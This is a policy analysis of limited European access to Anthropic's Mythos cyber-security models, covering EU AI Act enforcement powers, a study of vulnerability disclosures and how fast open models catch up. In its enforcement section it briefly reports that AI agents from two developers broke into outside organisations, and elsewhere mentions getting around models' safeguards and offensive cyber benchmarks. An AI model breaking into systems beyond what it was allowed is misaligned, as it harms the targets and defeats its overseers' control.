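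Any new member that met Anthropic's security requirements within a week would have received Mythos Preview and could have kept it through the June shutdown. A German or French company may therefore have been searching its own code for vulnerabilities three months before ENISA began. Nobody has publicly confirmed such a case. Anthropic did not name the new members, and a company has little reason to announce such a search.

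In an action plan that July, the European Commission (2026) recommended that companies outside the programme start with the AI tools already available, including open-source models. The advice was sensible and close to what de Vries had said in May, but it did not give the finance ministers the access they had asked for.

### Which explanations fit the dates?

Anthropic has given no public reason for the delay. In June and again in September, it declined to comment on the talks with ENISA. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Financial Times in April that he was keen to share Mythos with governments allied to the United States, so the company's stated policy favoured access.

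Of the 156 days, 55 passed before the offer became public, 11 between the offer and the June directive, 18 under the directive, and 72 after its withdrawal. The reasons for the delay may differ between these periods.

The idea that friction over EU regulation caused the delay is conjecture, and most of the evidence is against it. Anthropic had signed the EU's code of practice, and it put Fable 5 on sale in Europe in June. OpenAI faced the same rules and still made an offer. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, thought the EU had been sidelined because Mythos was not on its market. That would explain why the EU had little leverage, but it doesn't show that Anthropic kept Mythos away to avoid regulators. Regulation may even have helped the EU get access. In May Regnier said that the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, once its AI Act enforcement powers began in August.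 ENISA had the model 39 days after those powers began. The Commission has not said whether this pressure led to the access.

A shortage of computing power is no better supported as an explanation for the delay. American officials reportedly worried about one in April, but Anthropic rejected that concern, and no source connects it to ENISA. Tests by one agency would also have added little to the computing load from the organisations that joined Glasswing in June.

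The lack of a European AISI better explains what happened in April. The AI Office had more than 125 staff but, according to The Decoder, had struggled with rigid pay and slow hiring, while AISI already had a record of useful tests. Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, suggested that Anthropic wanted only the best outside testers and as little "leak risk and bureaucratic drag" as possible, and called the AI Office "an unknown quantity". The difference between the two bodies is documented, but Law is inferring that it decided the matter. His explanation fits the summer less well, because Anthropic made its offer to ENISA before the EU had built anything like AISI. A secure testing platform that the Commission is developing with its own research centre was not due until the end of 2026.

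In April, CISA, the American agency responsible for defending civilian networks, also lacked access to Mythos Preview, although other parts of the US government were using it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic's first list was short enough to exclude even this obvious American candidate, which weakens any explanation based on hostility to Brussels.

White House resistance is the best documented of the outside obstacles. Officials opposed a wider release in April, ordered restrictions on foreign use in June, and were still discussing foreign partners with Anthropic after the order ended. But no published evidence shows that they objected to ENISA in particular. Britain's AISI was using Mythos 5 by 28 July, 44 days before the Commission's confirmation, so by then being a foreign agency was not enough on its own to keep ENISA out.

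The strongest evidence suggests that the terms of use caused the last 72 days of the wait. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports that the two sides had spent the preceding months negotiating how far ENISA could use the model. This fits what sources on both conditions had said in June. The exact obstacle to an agreement is not known. The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos* guessed that the issues were control over data, the sharing of findings with member states, and the range of systems ENISA could test.

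Another guess is that Anthropic feared leaks from a body serving 27 governments. This is plausible, because if ENISA found an unpatched flaw in a common router and warned every national agency, many people would know about the flaw before a fix existed. But no one involved has said publicly that this was the problem, and the US government's wishes may also have shaped the terms.

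## Could EU law have compelled access?

EU law could not have compelled access in April 2026. Since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to demand access to any general-purpose model that a company offers in the EU, and to fine a company that refuses. Lawyers disagree about whether this power covers models that a developer keeps to itself or offers only outside the EU. The AI Act gives the Commission a right to inspect models, which is of limited help to a bank that wants to use a model to repair its software.

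### Which models the Act covers

The Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The law firm Freshfields explains that, under Article 3(9), a company does this when it first supplies the model there as part of its business, even for free. Examples in the Commission's guidelines include offering the model through a cloud service and copying it onto a customer's own computers.

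A developer can place a model on the EU market without offering it to the general public. Article 3(10), as quoted in Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, requires only supply "for distribution or use". If Anthropic let a single power company in Lyon use Mythos, it would probably be placing the model on the EU market, even if free credits covered the bill. The Act might not apply, however, if Anthropic gave no customers in the EU access.

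Models that a company uses only internally are harder to classify. The guidelines cover them if they are essential to a product or service for others, or if they affect the rights of people in the EU. Weil's *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?* says the Act covers a financial company's model that helps staff advise clients on investments, but not a model that only helps employees draft internal reports. An AI developer's unreleased model falls between these examples. If it writes much of the code for the next product sold in Europe, lawyers could disagree about whether it is essential to that product or its work counts as research.

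Two exemptions in the EU AI Act weaken the case that it could have compelled access before release. Article 2(6) exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) calls the coverage of internal use an "open question", but says the Act arguably applies unless the model serves only scientific research.

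The Commission told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that a developer's duties for a model run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". But Pistillo points out that what a developer must do before releasing a covered model is a separate question from whether the Act covers a model that never leaves the company.

### What the Commission can demand

Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can do this only if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient to judge whether the company is complying, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Cyberattack is one of the systemic risks the Act's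 rules address.

The Commission can then request access through an API (a connection that lets outside software use the model) or by other technical means, including source code. It may appoint independent experts to do the testing. The request must state the reasons for it, a deadline and the fines for refusal. Before requesting access, the AI Office can discuss the company's own tests and safeguards with the company, but doesn't have to.

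Article 93 lets the Commission order a company to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1 percent or €7.5 million for refusing access, but this appears to be a mistake, because Article 101 applies the 3 percent limit to refusals as well. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) also lists refusal of access among the grounds for a fine under Article 101.

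In July, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed other parts of the Act but did not change the August date or Article 92. It also added a second route to access, through AI systems, which are finished products such as chatbots. If one company makes both the model and the system, the new Article 75a generally lets the AI Office order access to the system and inspect the company's premises in the EU. This adds little for a model that runs in the United States and has no European users.

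### Three models, three answers

Mythos Preview in April is the clearest case. The AI Office could request access but not compel it, because its enforcement powers would not begin for almost four months. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* concluded at the time that no regulator had the authority to demand the model. It was also doubtful whether Mythos Preview was on the EU market, since every recipient Anthropic had named was American. That obstacle may have disappeared in June, when organisations in seven EU countries reportedly joined Project Glasswing, but the lack of enforcement powers was enough to rule out compulsion.

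Fable 5 was on public sale in the EU from 1 July, after a brief first appearance in June. Until 2 August, the AI Office had to rely on Anthropic's cooperation. From then on it could almost certainly demand access, because Fable 5 is too new for the grace period that older models have until August 2027 (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The AI Office would still need one of its two grounds, but investigating systemic risk is an obvious one for a model that needs special filters to stop it from helping attackers.

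That power may also have reached Mythos 5, because it has the same underlying model as Fable 5. Article 92 gives access to the model, not just to the product that customers see. According to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), the Commission also treats a model's lifecycle as running from its large pre-training run through all later development and use. On that view, the AI Office could have asked for the model behind Fable 5 with its filters switched off, which would have been close to Mythos 5. It could have done so more than five weeks before the Commission confirmed ENISA's access.

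Anthropic could reply that it never offered the unfiltered version in Europe. The reply is not very strong, because testers who can't get past the filters can't measure what happens when the filters fail. Still, no court appears to have ruled on the point.

Mythos 5.1 is the hardest case because only American organisations could use it at its launch on 1 September, so taken by itself it was probably not on the EU market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" and that experts have not agreed how far the AI Office can use its powers on a model before release. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the office has the powers it needs. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that models never released to the public may still fall under the Act.

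These experts were mostly discussing models in testing or internal use, whereas Mythos 5.1 already had outside users in another country. The Commission's better argument is again that Mythos 5.1 shares a model with a public version. Anthropic released that version, Fable 5.1, on the same day, and if it sold Fable 5.1 in the EU, the AI Office could claim access to the shared model. This is plausible but much less certain than the case for Fable 5. If Anthropic had built a separate model for Americans only, the Commission would have to rely on the disputed arguments about unreleased models.

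US law could also conflict with an EU demand for access. The US withdrew its June export order a month before the EU's powers began, so the two were never in force together. If they had been, Anthropic might have faced an EU fine for refusing access and US penalties for granting it.

### What companies promised in the Code of Practice

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that the Commission endorsed in 2025. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Christoph. In *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, Bertuzzi (2026) reports that Meta is the notable exception among leading Western developers. Meta must still obey the Act, and the Commission has told companies that have not signed the Code to expect more requests for information.

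Under the Code, signatories should have qualified independent evaluators test any model with systemic risk. A company can skip this if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if the company searches early and finds no suitable evaluator. Once a model is on the market, signatories should also give outside evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards.

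The promise is fairly demanding, but it doesn't entitle the AI Office or ENISA to do the testing. A company could use evaluators from Britain or the United States, so Anthropic could have kept its promise on outside evaluation without giving Mythos to any EU body.

### A right to inspect is not a right to use

If the AI Office obtained Mythos 5 under Article 92, it could run the model against a simulated company network and measure how far the model got. It could not lend the model to a Portuguese bank to search the bank's payment software, because an evaluation has to serve one of the two purposes in the article. Article 92 also gives ENISA no right of its own. ENISA got Mythos 5 by agreement with Anthropic.

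Under Article 93, the Commission can remove a model from the EU market but cannot make a company sell one there. If it removed Fable 5, European network defenders would have fewer tools.

The Commission's plans suggest that it sees the same gap. Its July action plan on cybersecurity and AI announced a "European Blueprint" for structured access to advanced models. *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook, 2026) says the blueprint will include measures for when a provider or a foreign government restricts or withdraws access. Such a plan would be less necessary if European organisations already had a legal right to use the models.

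### Did strict rules keep Mythos out?

The comparison with Britain seems to support this claim, but it can't isolate the effect of the law. AISI has no legal power over developers and got Mythos Preview in April, while the EU, which has the strictest AI law of the three, did not get it until September. AISI also had much else to offer developers. Britain then lacked access to Mythos 5.1 at launch, although its own rules had not changed.

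Anthropic's choice of products for Europe is better evidence. The company sold Europeans Fable 5, which the AI Act clearly covers, and held back Mythos, which it at most arguably covered. A company that wanted to avoid the Act would have sold Mythos and held back Fable 5.

The rules may still cause shorter delays. Bertuzzi expects some advanced models could reach the EU a few weeks late while companies finish their compliance work. That is much less than five months, and much of the work for Fable 5 would have covered the model it shares with Mythos 5.

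Britain has shown that a government can get early access without a law. It is not yet known whether a law would make that access more secure, because the Commission has used only the mildest of its new powers.

### Letters, but no inspections

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It sent them to more than 30 companies, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. The safety questions covered security, independent outside testing and monitoring after release. In September the Commission would not say whether Anthropic and OpenAI were among the recipients.

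In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies after their AI agents had broken into outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. If the formal answers are also insufficient, the AI Office will have one of its two grounds for demanding access to the models. Lawyers have already objected that such tests fall outside the Act because of its research exemption, so this investigation may settle part of the argument about unreleased models.

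By early December there was no public sign that the Commission had demanded access to a model under Article 92, ordered a measure under Article 93 or fined a developer. The AI Office has said it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues". In September a Commission spokesperson raised the possibility of recalling models, but only for extreme cases.

Staffing is another reason for caution. The unit that holds the new powers had 36 people when those powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). AISI has more than 100 technical staff. Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. The Digital Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office, but leaves the amount to the normal budget procedure and so creates no posts by itself.

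Outside experts can make up some of the difference. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a panel of 60 independent scientists and a lead scientific adviser from Oxford, Alessandro Abate. The Commission also plans to draw on specialised AI safety firms. But CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) argued in June that the AI Office must be able to test models' ability to carry out attacks itself, so that it doesn't depend on developers' reports.

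The AI Office could probably have run a useful test of Fable 5 in the autumn with hired experts, though it would have struggled to match AISI's simulated networks.

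## What does a country lose when it is left out?

A country without early access mostly loses time it could have used to fix the software that it makes or maintains itself. It loses much less on American software, because the makers of Windows and Chrome send the same fixes to customers everywhere. Nobody has measured the loss in Europe. The best evidence comes from the companies that did have access. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Thomas Mosk, 2026) compares the flaws these companies published before and after they got Mythos Preview with the record of firms without access.

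### How the study works

A disclosed software flaw normally gets an entry in a public register, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. The entry gives the date, the affected products and often the finder. Mosk gathered 177,104 flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026, nearly all of them from this register. He assigned each flaw to the firm whose product contained it and counted each firm's flaws by month.

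The 13 members of his group with access are the twelve organisations named at Glasswing's launch and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group has 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to small router makers. Anthropic's terms barred all of them throughout the study, so none can have received the model partway through.

Counting flaws at the 13 firms alone would not show much, because firms everywhere may have published more flaws in 2026 for other reasons, such as better public AI tools. Mosk therefore uses difference-in-differences, in which the second group shows what would probably have happened without access. Suppose an American firm published 20 flaws a month before April and 50 a month afterwards, while a Chinese firm went from 4 to 5. The Chinese firm's count grew by a quarter, and at that rate the American firm would have reached 25 without the model. It reached 50,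 so the estimated effect of access is a doubling of its output.

A regression makes this comparison for all 280 firms, using data from the six months before and the six months after the launch. It models the logarithm of a firm's monthly flaw count using the firm's usual level, changes common to all firms that month, and whether the firm had Mythos. Adding one to each count before taking the logarithm keeps months without flaws in the data.

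The method assumes that both groups would have grown at the same rate without the model. No test can prove this, but Mosk's checks support it. The two groups did not diverge significantly in the months before the partners got the model. When he treated April 2025 as the launch date, he found no effect.

### What changed at the firms with access

The regression coefficient on access is 0.784, which means that with access the firms published about 2.2 times (e^0.784) as many flaws as they otherwise would have. From a starting level of 29 a month, that is about 36 more per firm each month, or about 470 for the whole group.

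High-impact flaws, which could do more damage than the median flaw, rose by about 150 percent, or 23 more per firm each month, so the increase was not mainly in trivial flaws. The model also found more than memory errors, which AI finds most easily and which often crash the program, confirming the error. Flaws that can be found only by understanding what the program is supposed to do, such as a missing permission check, rose about as much.

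Flaws credited to the firms' own staff rose from about 4 per firm each month to 32, which is the most direct sign that the model was finding new flaws. The median time between reserving a register entry and publishing it also fell, from 75 days to 22. It would have risen if the firms had been publishing old flaws they had held back.

Mosk found no slowdown in repairs and can rule out one of more than about 13 percent. He used flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes outside researchers' findings to software makers and records when the repair arrives.

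The results on attacks are weaker. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 percent of the firms' flaws within a month of publication, and that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms. But the number of the firms' flaws that attackers exploited within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month, so the lower share does not show that Mythos prevented attacks. The share can fall simply because the total number of flaws rises. For example, 6.5 out of 400 flaws is 1.6 percent, while 6.5 out of 670 is 1 percent. Mosk calls the decline "suggestive rather than established".

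The study shows that the firms removed many flaws that attackers were not yet using, but not that their customers suffered fewer attacks. Any such benefit would probably take longer than six months to appear, because most of the exploits that attackers used that summer predated the launch.

Firms without the model got a little indirect help. Outside researchers find many of the flaws in software, and software makers pay them for each valid report. After the launch, researchers who had previously worked only on the 13 firms' code reported, on average, 57 percent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' code. European software makers may have gained from this, but not much, because Mosk's averages imply roughly 30 extra reported flaws a month across thousands of firms.

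### Why the figure for Europe is probably lower

The comparison with China overstates what a European firm lost by not having Mythos. Chinese firms could not use any of Anthropic's models, whereas a German firm could buy Claude Opus 4.6 from February. When Mosk allows for a separate effect starting that month, the estimated effect of Mythos falls from about 120 percent to about 63 percent. The lower estimate may be somewhat too low, because he counts March as a month without Mythos, although many partners were already using it.

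He also compares the 13 firms with 26 large non-Chinese firms, which could buy public Claude models. Here the increase is only about 40 percent, and the statistical evidence for it is weaker. This comparison has to stop in May, because some of the 26 may have joined when Anthropic added about 150 organisations on 2 June. That explains part of the difference, since even against the Chinese firms the effect was smaller in the first two months than later in the summer.

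Neither comparison is a randomized experiment. Anthropic chose large, well-staffed firms with a lot of software to search, and a smaller company might get less out of the same model. Chinese firms also publish under different rules, which require them to report flaws to a ministry within two days. Mosk found no sign that Chinese disclosure had tightened around the launch, but he can't see flaws that never reach a public database.

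The same problem affects the firms with access. Anthropic and its partners said in May that they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, far more than the extra 470 a month that reached the public record. The study may therefore understate how many flaws the model found.

### The European firm in the appendix

Most of the 26 non-Chinese firms are American, but Mosk's appendix also lists SAP, the German maker of business software. The table compares SAP's average number of published flaws per month with the averages for some other firms.

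| Firm | Position at the launch | Jan 2024–Mar 2026 | Apr–May 2026 | Jun–Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Launch partner | 99.6 | 177.5 | 592.2 |
| Apple | Launch partner | 56.3 | 59.0 | 128.8 |
| Cisco | Launch partner | 27.8 | 29.5 | 74.8 |
| SAP | Not a named partner | 15.3 | 16.5 | 20.5 |
| Oracle | Not a named partner | 27.9 | 67.0 | 718.5 |
| Intel | Not a named partner | 25.5 | 13.0 | 17.8 |
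| Huawei | Barred | 18.6 | 16.0 | 12.0 |

In April and May, SAP's count of published flaws rose about as little as those of Apple and Cisco, which had Mythos. In the summer, Apple and Cisco published more than twice as many flaws as before the launch, while SAP published about a third more. This difference would be expected if SAP lacked Mythos, but it is thin evidence. Intel's count fell, and Oracle's rose 25-fold. SAP may also have joined Glasswing in June, since the unnamed new members reportedly included German organisations.

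Mosk's estimates still give a rough idea of the stakes. Suppose a European software maker of SAP's size went without Mythos for five months. If the 40 percent figure applied, it would have published about 30 fewer flaws than it could have with access. The Chinese comparison's 120 percent would put the shortfall at nearly 100, which is probably too high for a firm that could buy other Claude models. Attackers exploited about 1.1 percent of the 26 firms' flaws within three months of publication. At that rate, at most about one of the missing flaws would be one that attackers soon exploited. One can be enough to do great harm if thousands of companies run the software, but it would be far from leaving a country defenceless.

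The appendix is even less informative about banks. The comparison group includes five American banks, none of which published any flaws. Four of them were reportedly testing Mythos in April, so they should not count as firms without access. Including them does not affect the result, because their counts were zero before and after. JPMorganChase, a launch partner, also published none. A bank that finds a flaw in its own payment system repairs it and has no reason to publish it, so this method could not detect the benefit of access, however large.

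### Using repaired software and repairing one's own

A bank in Porto, for example, gets most of the benefit of Glasswing for its Windows laptops and Cisco network equipment without being a member.

The bank also runs a payment program that its own programmers have extended for thirty years. No American company has the code, so nobody will send the bank a repair. From April, JPMorganChase could use Mythos to search its equivalent program for flaws, but the Porto bank had no access to the model. A German maker of factory controllers, whose customers depend on it for repairs, is in the same position, as is a tax office that runs custom software. Their losses are real, but there is little public evidence of them.

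How much they lose also depends on what they could use instead. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in turning known flaws into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, against 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, according to figures that Mosk collected. Customers could buy the two weaker models, though with safeguards that block some security work. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is any better than other models at finding flaws. ExploitBench doesn't test this, because it gives the model the flaw. The growth in disclosures at the 13 firms is better evidence against him, though some of them may also have been using other new tools. From August, the loss was probably smaller for companies that could have Mythos 5 scan their code through Anthropic's Claude Security product.

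Even with American software, users benefit only if they install the repair. Mosk found that Linux distributors, including two with European roots, Ubuntu and SUSE, passed on repairs about as quickly as before, although their security teams had no access to Mythos. He could not observe whether their users then installed them. Attackers can also learn from a published repair where the flaw was. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn such clues into working exploits, which leaves users less time to update. In Mosk's data, the number of flaws with publicly available exploit code rose by about two thirds at the firms with access, roughly in line with disclosures, though recorded attacks did not.

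A hospital that installs updates within days gains from Glasswing, while one that takes three months may be more exposed than before. Access to Mythos would not change that. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that basic failings still account for most successful intrusions, and that AI-run campaigns so far have relied on unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. They expect the danger of depending on foreign models to grow as the models become more capable. In 2026, many public agencies would have gained more from a working update routine than from a place in Glasswing.

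### Most of the flaws are still there

The organisations with early access also could not use all of their head start. Anthropic itself searches open-source software for flaws, reports them to maintainers, and publishes running totals. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduces the totals for 22 May, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had repaired 97.

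By September the number of suspected flaws had reached 26,153. Patrick Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found only 202 (0.8 percent) marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while Anthropic's summary page gave 421 for the same period. On either count, maintainers had fixed fewer than 2 percent of the suspected flaws. Garrity suspected that poor record-keeping explained the difference between the counts. Delay may explain some of it, since Anthropic's *About this dashboard* says the company lists a flaw's identifiers only after its disclosure period has ended.

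The 0.8 percent is a little unfair to the maintainers, because Anthropic had not yet told them about most of the flaws. A better comparison counts only the flaws it had reported. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 of 37,966 suspected flaws, and maintainers had repaired 629 of those, or about 12 percent, up from 6 percent in May (Anthropic, 2026). Garrity's employer, the security firm VulnCheck, again found far fewer repairs in the ledger. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217, only 15 more than in September, while Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings.

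The human work of checking and repairing flaws is still the slow part. By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the suspected flaws and confirmed 94 percent, but maintainers do not always agree. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used download tool curl, received five findings from Mythos. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability.

Much of this work falls to volunteers. In *Newsletter #017*, Ulises Gascón (2026) reports that the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, paused its security operations from 17 September to 6 October to give volunteers a rest. September was still its busiest month so far for published flaws.

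Mosk and Anthropic counted different sets of flaws, which may explain why Anthropic's figures seem to contradict Mosk's finding that repairs were no slower. Mosk measured publicly recorded flaws, many of them at large companies with paid security teams. Anthropic's totals cover open-source projects and include unrepaired flaws. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that these totals leave out whatever Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. Mosk also warns that firms may be delaying disclosure of flaws they have found because they have too few people to repair them.

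A country without access loses less than the number of discoveries suggests, because the firms with early access have repaired only part of what they found. But nearly 4,500 flaws that Anthropic had reported by November were still unrepaired, in software that both Europeans and Americans use. An attacker with a comparable model could find many of them.

### How long does the head start last?

Attackers will have a comparable model by the time somebody publishes one that anyone can download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains the institute's July estimate that these downloadable models lag the frontier by four to seven months. On 70 short security tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, performed similarly to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of four months. In longer attacks on simulated networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, released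 in November 2025, a lag of nearly seven months.

Both of those Claude models came out before Mythos Preview, and AISI warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would repeat that jump as quickly.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July. One test of its cyber capabilities, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and gives credit for each stage of an attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives Kimi K3 32 percent on this test, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, which is to run code of the attacker's choosing, while the American models reached it in an average of 20 of the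 41 cases.

Those American models were newer than Mythos Preview, so April's results are a more useful comparison. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, well below Mythos Preview's 57.2 percent. On The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average and finished once in ten attempts, while Mythos Preview had averaged 22 steps and finished three times. So more than three months after Glasswing's launch, the best open model was still clearly weaker than the one the partners had started with.

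The security firm Irregular saw faster progress on another test. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that no publicly evaluated model could solve any of the firm's long attack scenarios at the end of 2025. Closed models solved their first scenarios in early 2026, and Kimi K3 solved its first that summer.

In the newest measurement, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported on 8 December that Moonshot's next model had matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger protection. On one of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed 3 of 10 attacks and Mythos 5 completed 2, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*, which is a tie given so few attempts. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and a successful attack cost about $42 (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight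 AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*).

Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, about five months after Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June. That is within the range AISI gave in July, and the institute concluded that the gap had broadly held. The first Glasswing partners had a longer head start because they already had Mythos Preview, a model of similar strength. Their lead was roughly seven months counting from 7 April, and about eight for those who started several weeks earlier. ENISA had Mythos 5 by 10 September, which put it seven to twelve weeks ahead of anyone who waited for Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

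These figures describe the lead over attackers who depend on free models. A state intelligence service might build its own strong model, steal access to one, or find a way around a commercial model's safeguards. Against such an attacker, the first partners' lead may have been much shorter than seven months. The tests also measure attacks on networks. A bank mainly needs to find flaws in its own code, and none of the tests measures how far free models lag at that task.

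A firm that missed out in April could download a model roughly as strong as Mythos 5 by the end of November. But neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could take over the Zero Energy network, as GPT-6.2 Astra had done that month. If the lag stays near five months and developers keep restricting their best models, a country without early access will be about that far behind with every new generation.

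## How does unequal access change dependence and bargaining power?

A country that gets each new model about five months late has a reason to offer something for earlier access, and whoever controls the model can ask for concessions. Few such concessions are public. Anthropic made promises to Washington before the Commerce Department lifted the June directive, and the United Arab Emirates accepted American conditions in return for chips and data centres. Accounts of how Britain and the EU got their access mention no political concession, though the full terms are secret.

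### Power over hubs

Farrell and Newman (2019) use the term "weaponized interdependence" for the power a state gains by hosting the hub of a network that everyone uses. One of their main examples is SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange international payments. Banks join SWIFT because other banks already use it, and a bank that leaves alone loses contact with the rest. Businesses build such hubs for efficiency, and governments later find political uses for them.

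A state with legal authority over a network hub can cut others off from it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect. To do either, it also needs laws and agencies that let it act. The United States had these for bank payments and, with its allies' agreement, could both watch transfers and exclude countries. On the internet, it collected vast amounts of data but had no institution that could make American companies shut other countries out.

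In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner (2020) defines weaponized interdependence by the state's gain of "a bargaining advantage over others". A state can have that advantage without cutting anyone off, because the other side knows that it could.

### Is an AI model a hub?

Woodward and Rogoyski apply the theory to frontier AI, though they note that frontier AI has a few products and the cloud services behind them instead of a network. This weakens the chokepoint. If a bank moves from Claude to GPT, it has to rewrite and retest some software, but other banks' continued use of Claude does not hurt it.

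Farrell and Newman distinguish network power from the simpler case of a state that relies on another state's product and has no substitute. Mythos is closer to the simpler case, in which dependence ends when someone else offers an equivalent. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI*, assumed that rival frontier models were at most a few months behind and open models less than a year behind, so a ban could only gain time. Just Security goes further and describes the American strategy of controlling chokepoints as designed for "a world that no longer exists".

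For a buyer who needs the best model and won't use a Chinese one, Washington controls a chokepoint, at least until the next downloadable model catches up. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier AI and produced all fifty top-ranked models. A European customer who leaves Anthropic for OpenAI or Google is still dealing with a company under American law. Customers who bought through a cloud platform lost the two models in June at the same time as everyone else.

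The panopticon effect fits AI better. Everything a user sends to a hosted model, including source code, passes through the provider's computers, and Anthropic keeps Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days. Farrell and Newman describe American officials' broad legal authority to demand records about foreigners from technology companies. There is no public evidence that officials have used this authority on Glasswing members' traffic, but a foreign cyber agency has good reason to worry that they could.

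The United States also had to find a legal instrument. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that the country has no comprehensive federal AI law, which leaves the government with "ad hoc legal contortions" such as export controls. The Tech Policy Press article *How the US and China can step back from the battle for AI model supremacy* calls the result a de facto licensing regime that uses an "AI model chokepoint".

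Access can also follow political lines without a government order. Mosk observes that Anthropic's ban on Chinese and Russian firms was a private decision that had a similar effect to an export control.

### How dependent are users already?

In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) measured reliance on closed models across 74,029 papers on language technology. Nearly half of the papers published since 2023 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and 95 percent of that group used an OpenAI model. A third of the papers with closed models relied on at least one version that its developer has since shut down, so nobody can fully repeat those experiments through an official service.

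Companies, not governments, decided on those shutdowns, and users had no say. Companies routinely retire old models because keeping them available costs money. But more than half of the recent papers also used an open-weight model, so many researchers have an alternative. Use of closed models also varies by country. In France, only 25 percent of papers used them, the lowest share among the 20 countries and regions with the most papers, compared with about 56 percent in the United States.

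### The price of access: an illustration

A small model with invented numbers shows how a fallback changes the terms of a deal. Suppose access is worth v = 100 to a foreign government, and its outside option if the talks fail, d, is worth 0. Supplying access costs the other side c = 10 in computing, staff time and the risk of leaks.

A deal then creates a gain of v − d − c = 90. If the two sides split this evenly, the supplier gets its cost back plus half of the gain, so the price is:

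p = c + (v − d − c)/2 = (v − d + c)/2 = 55

This price takes the form of concessions by the buyer, such as limiting its work with Chinese companies or softening a regulation. If a rival supplier makes an offer worth 60 to the buyer, the gain from the original deal falls to 30 and the price to 25. The buyer benefits from the rival's offer even without accepting it.

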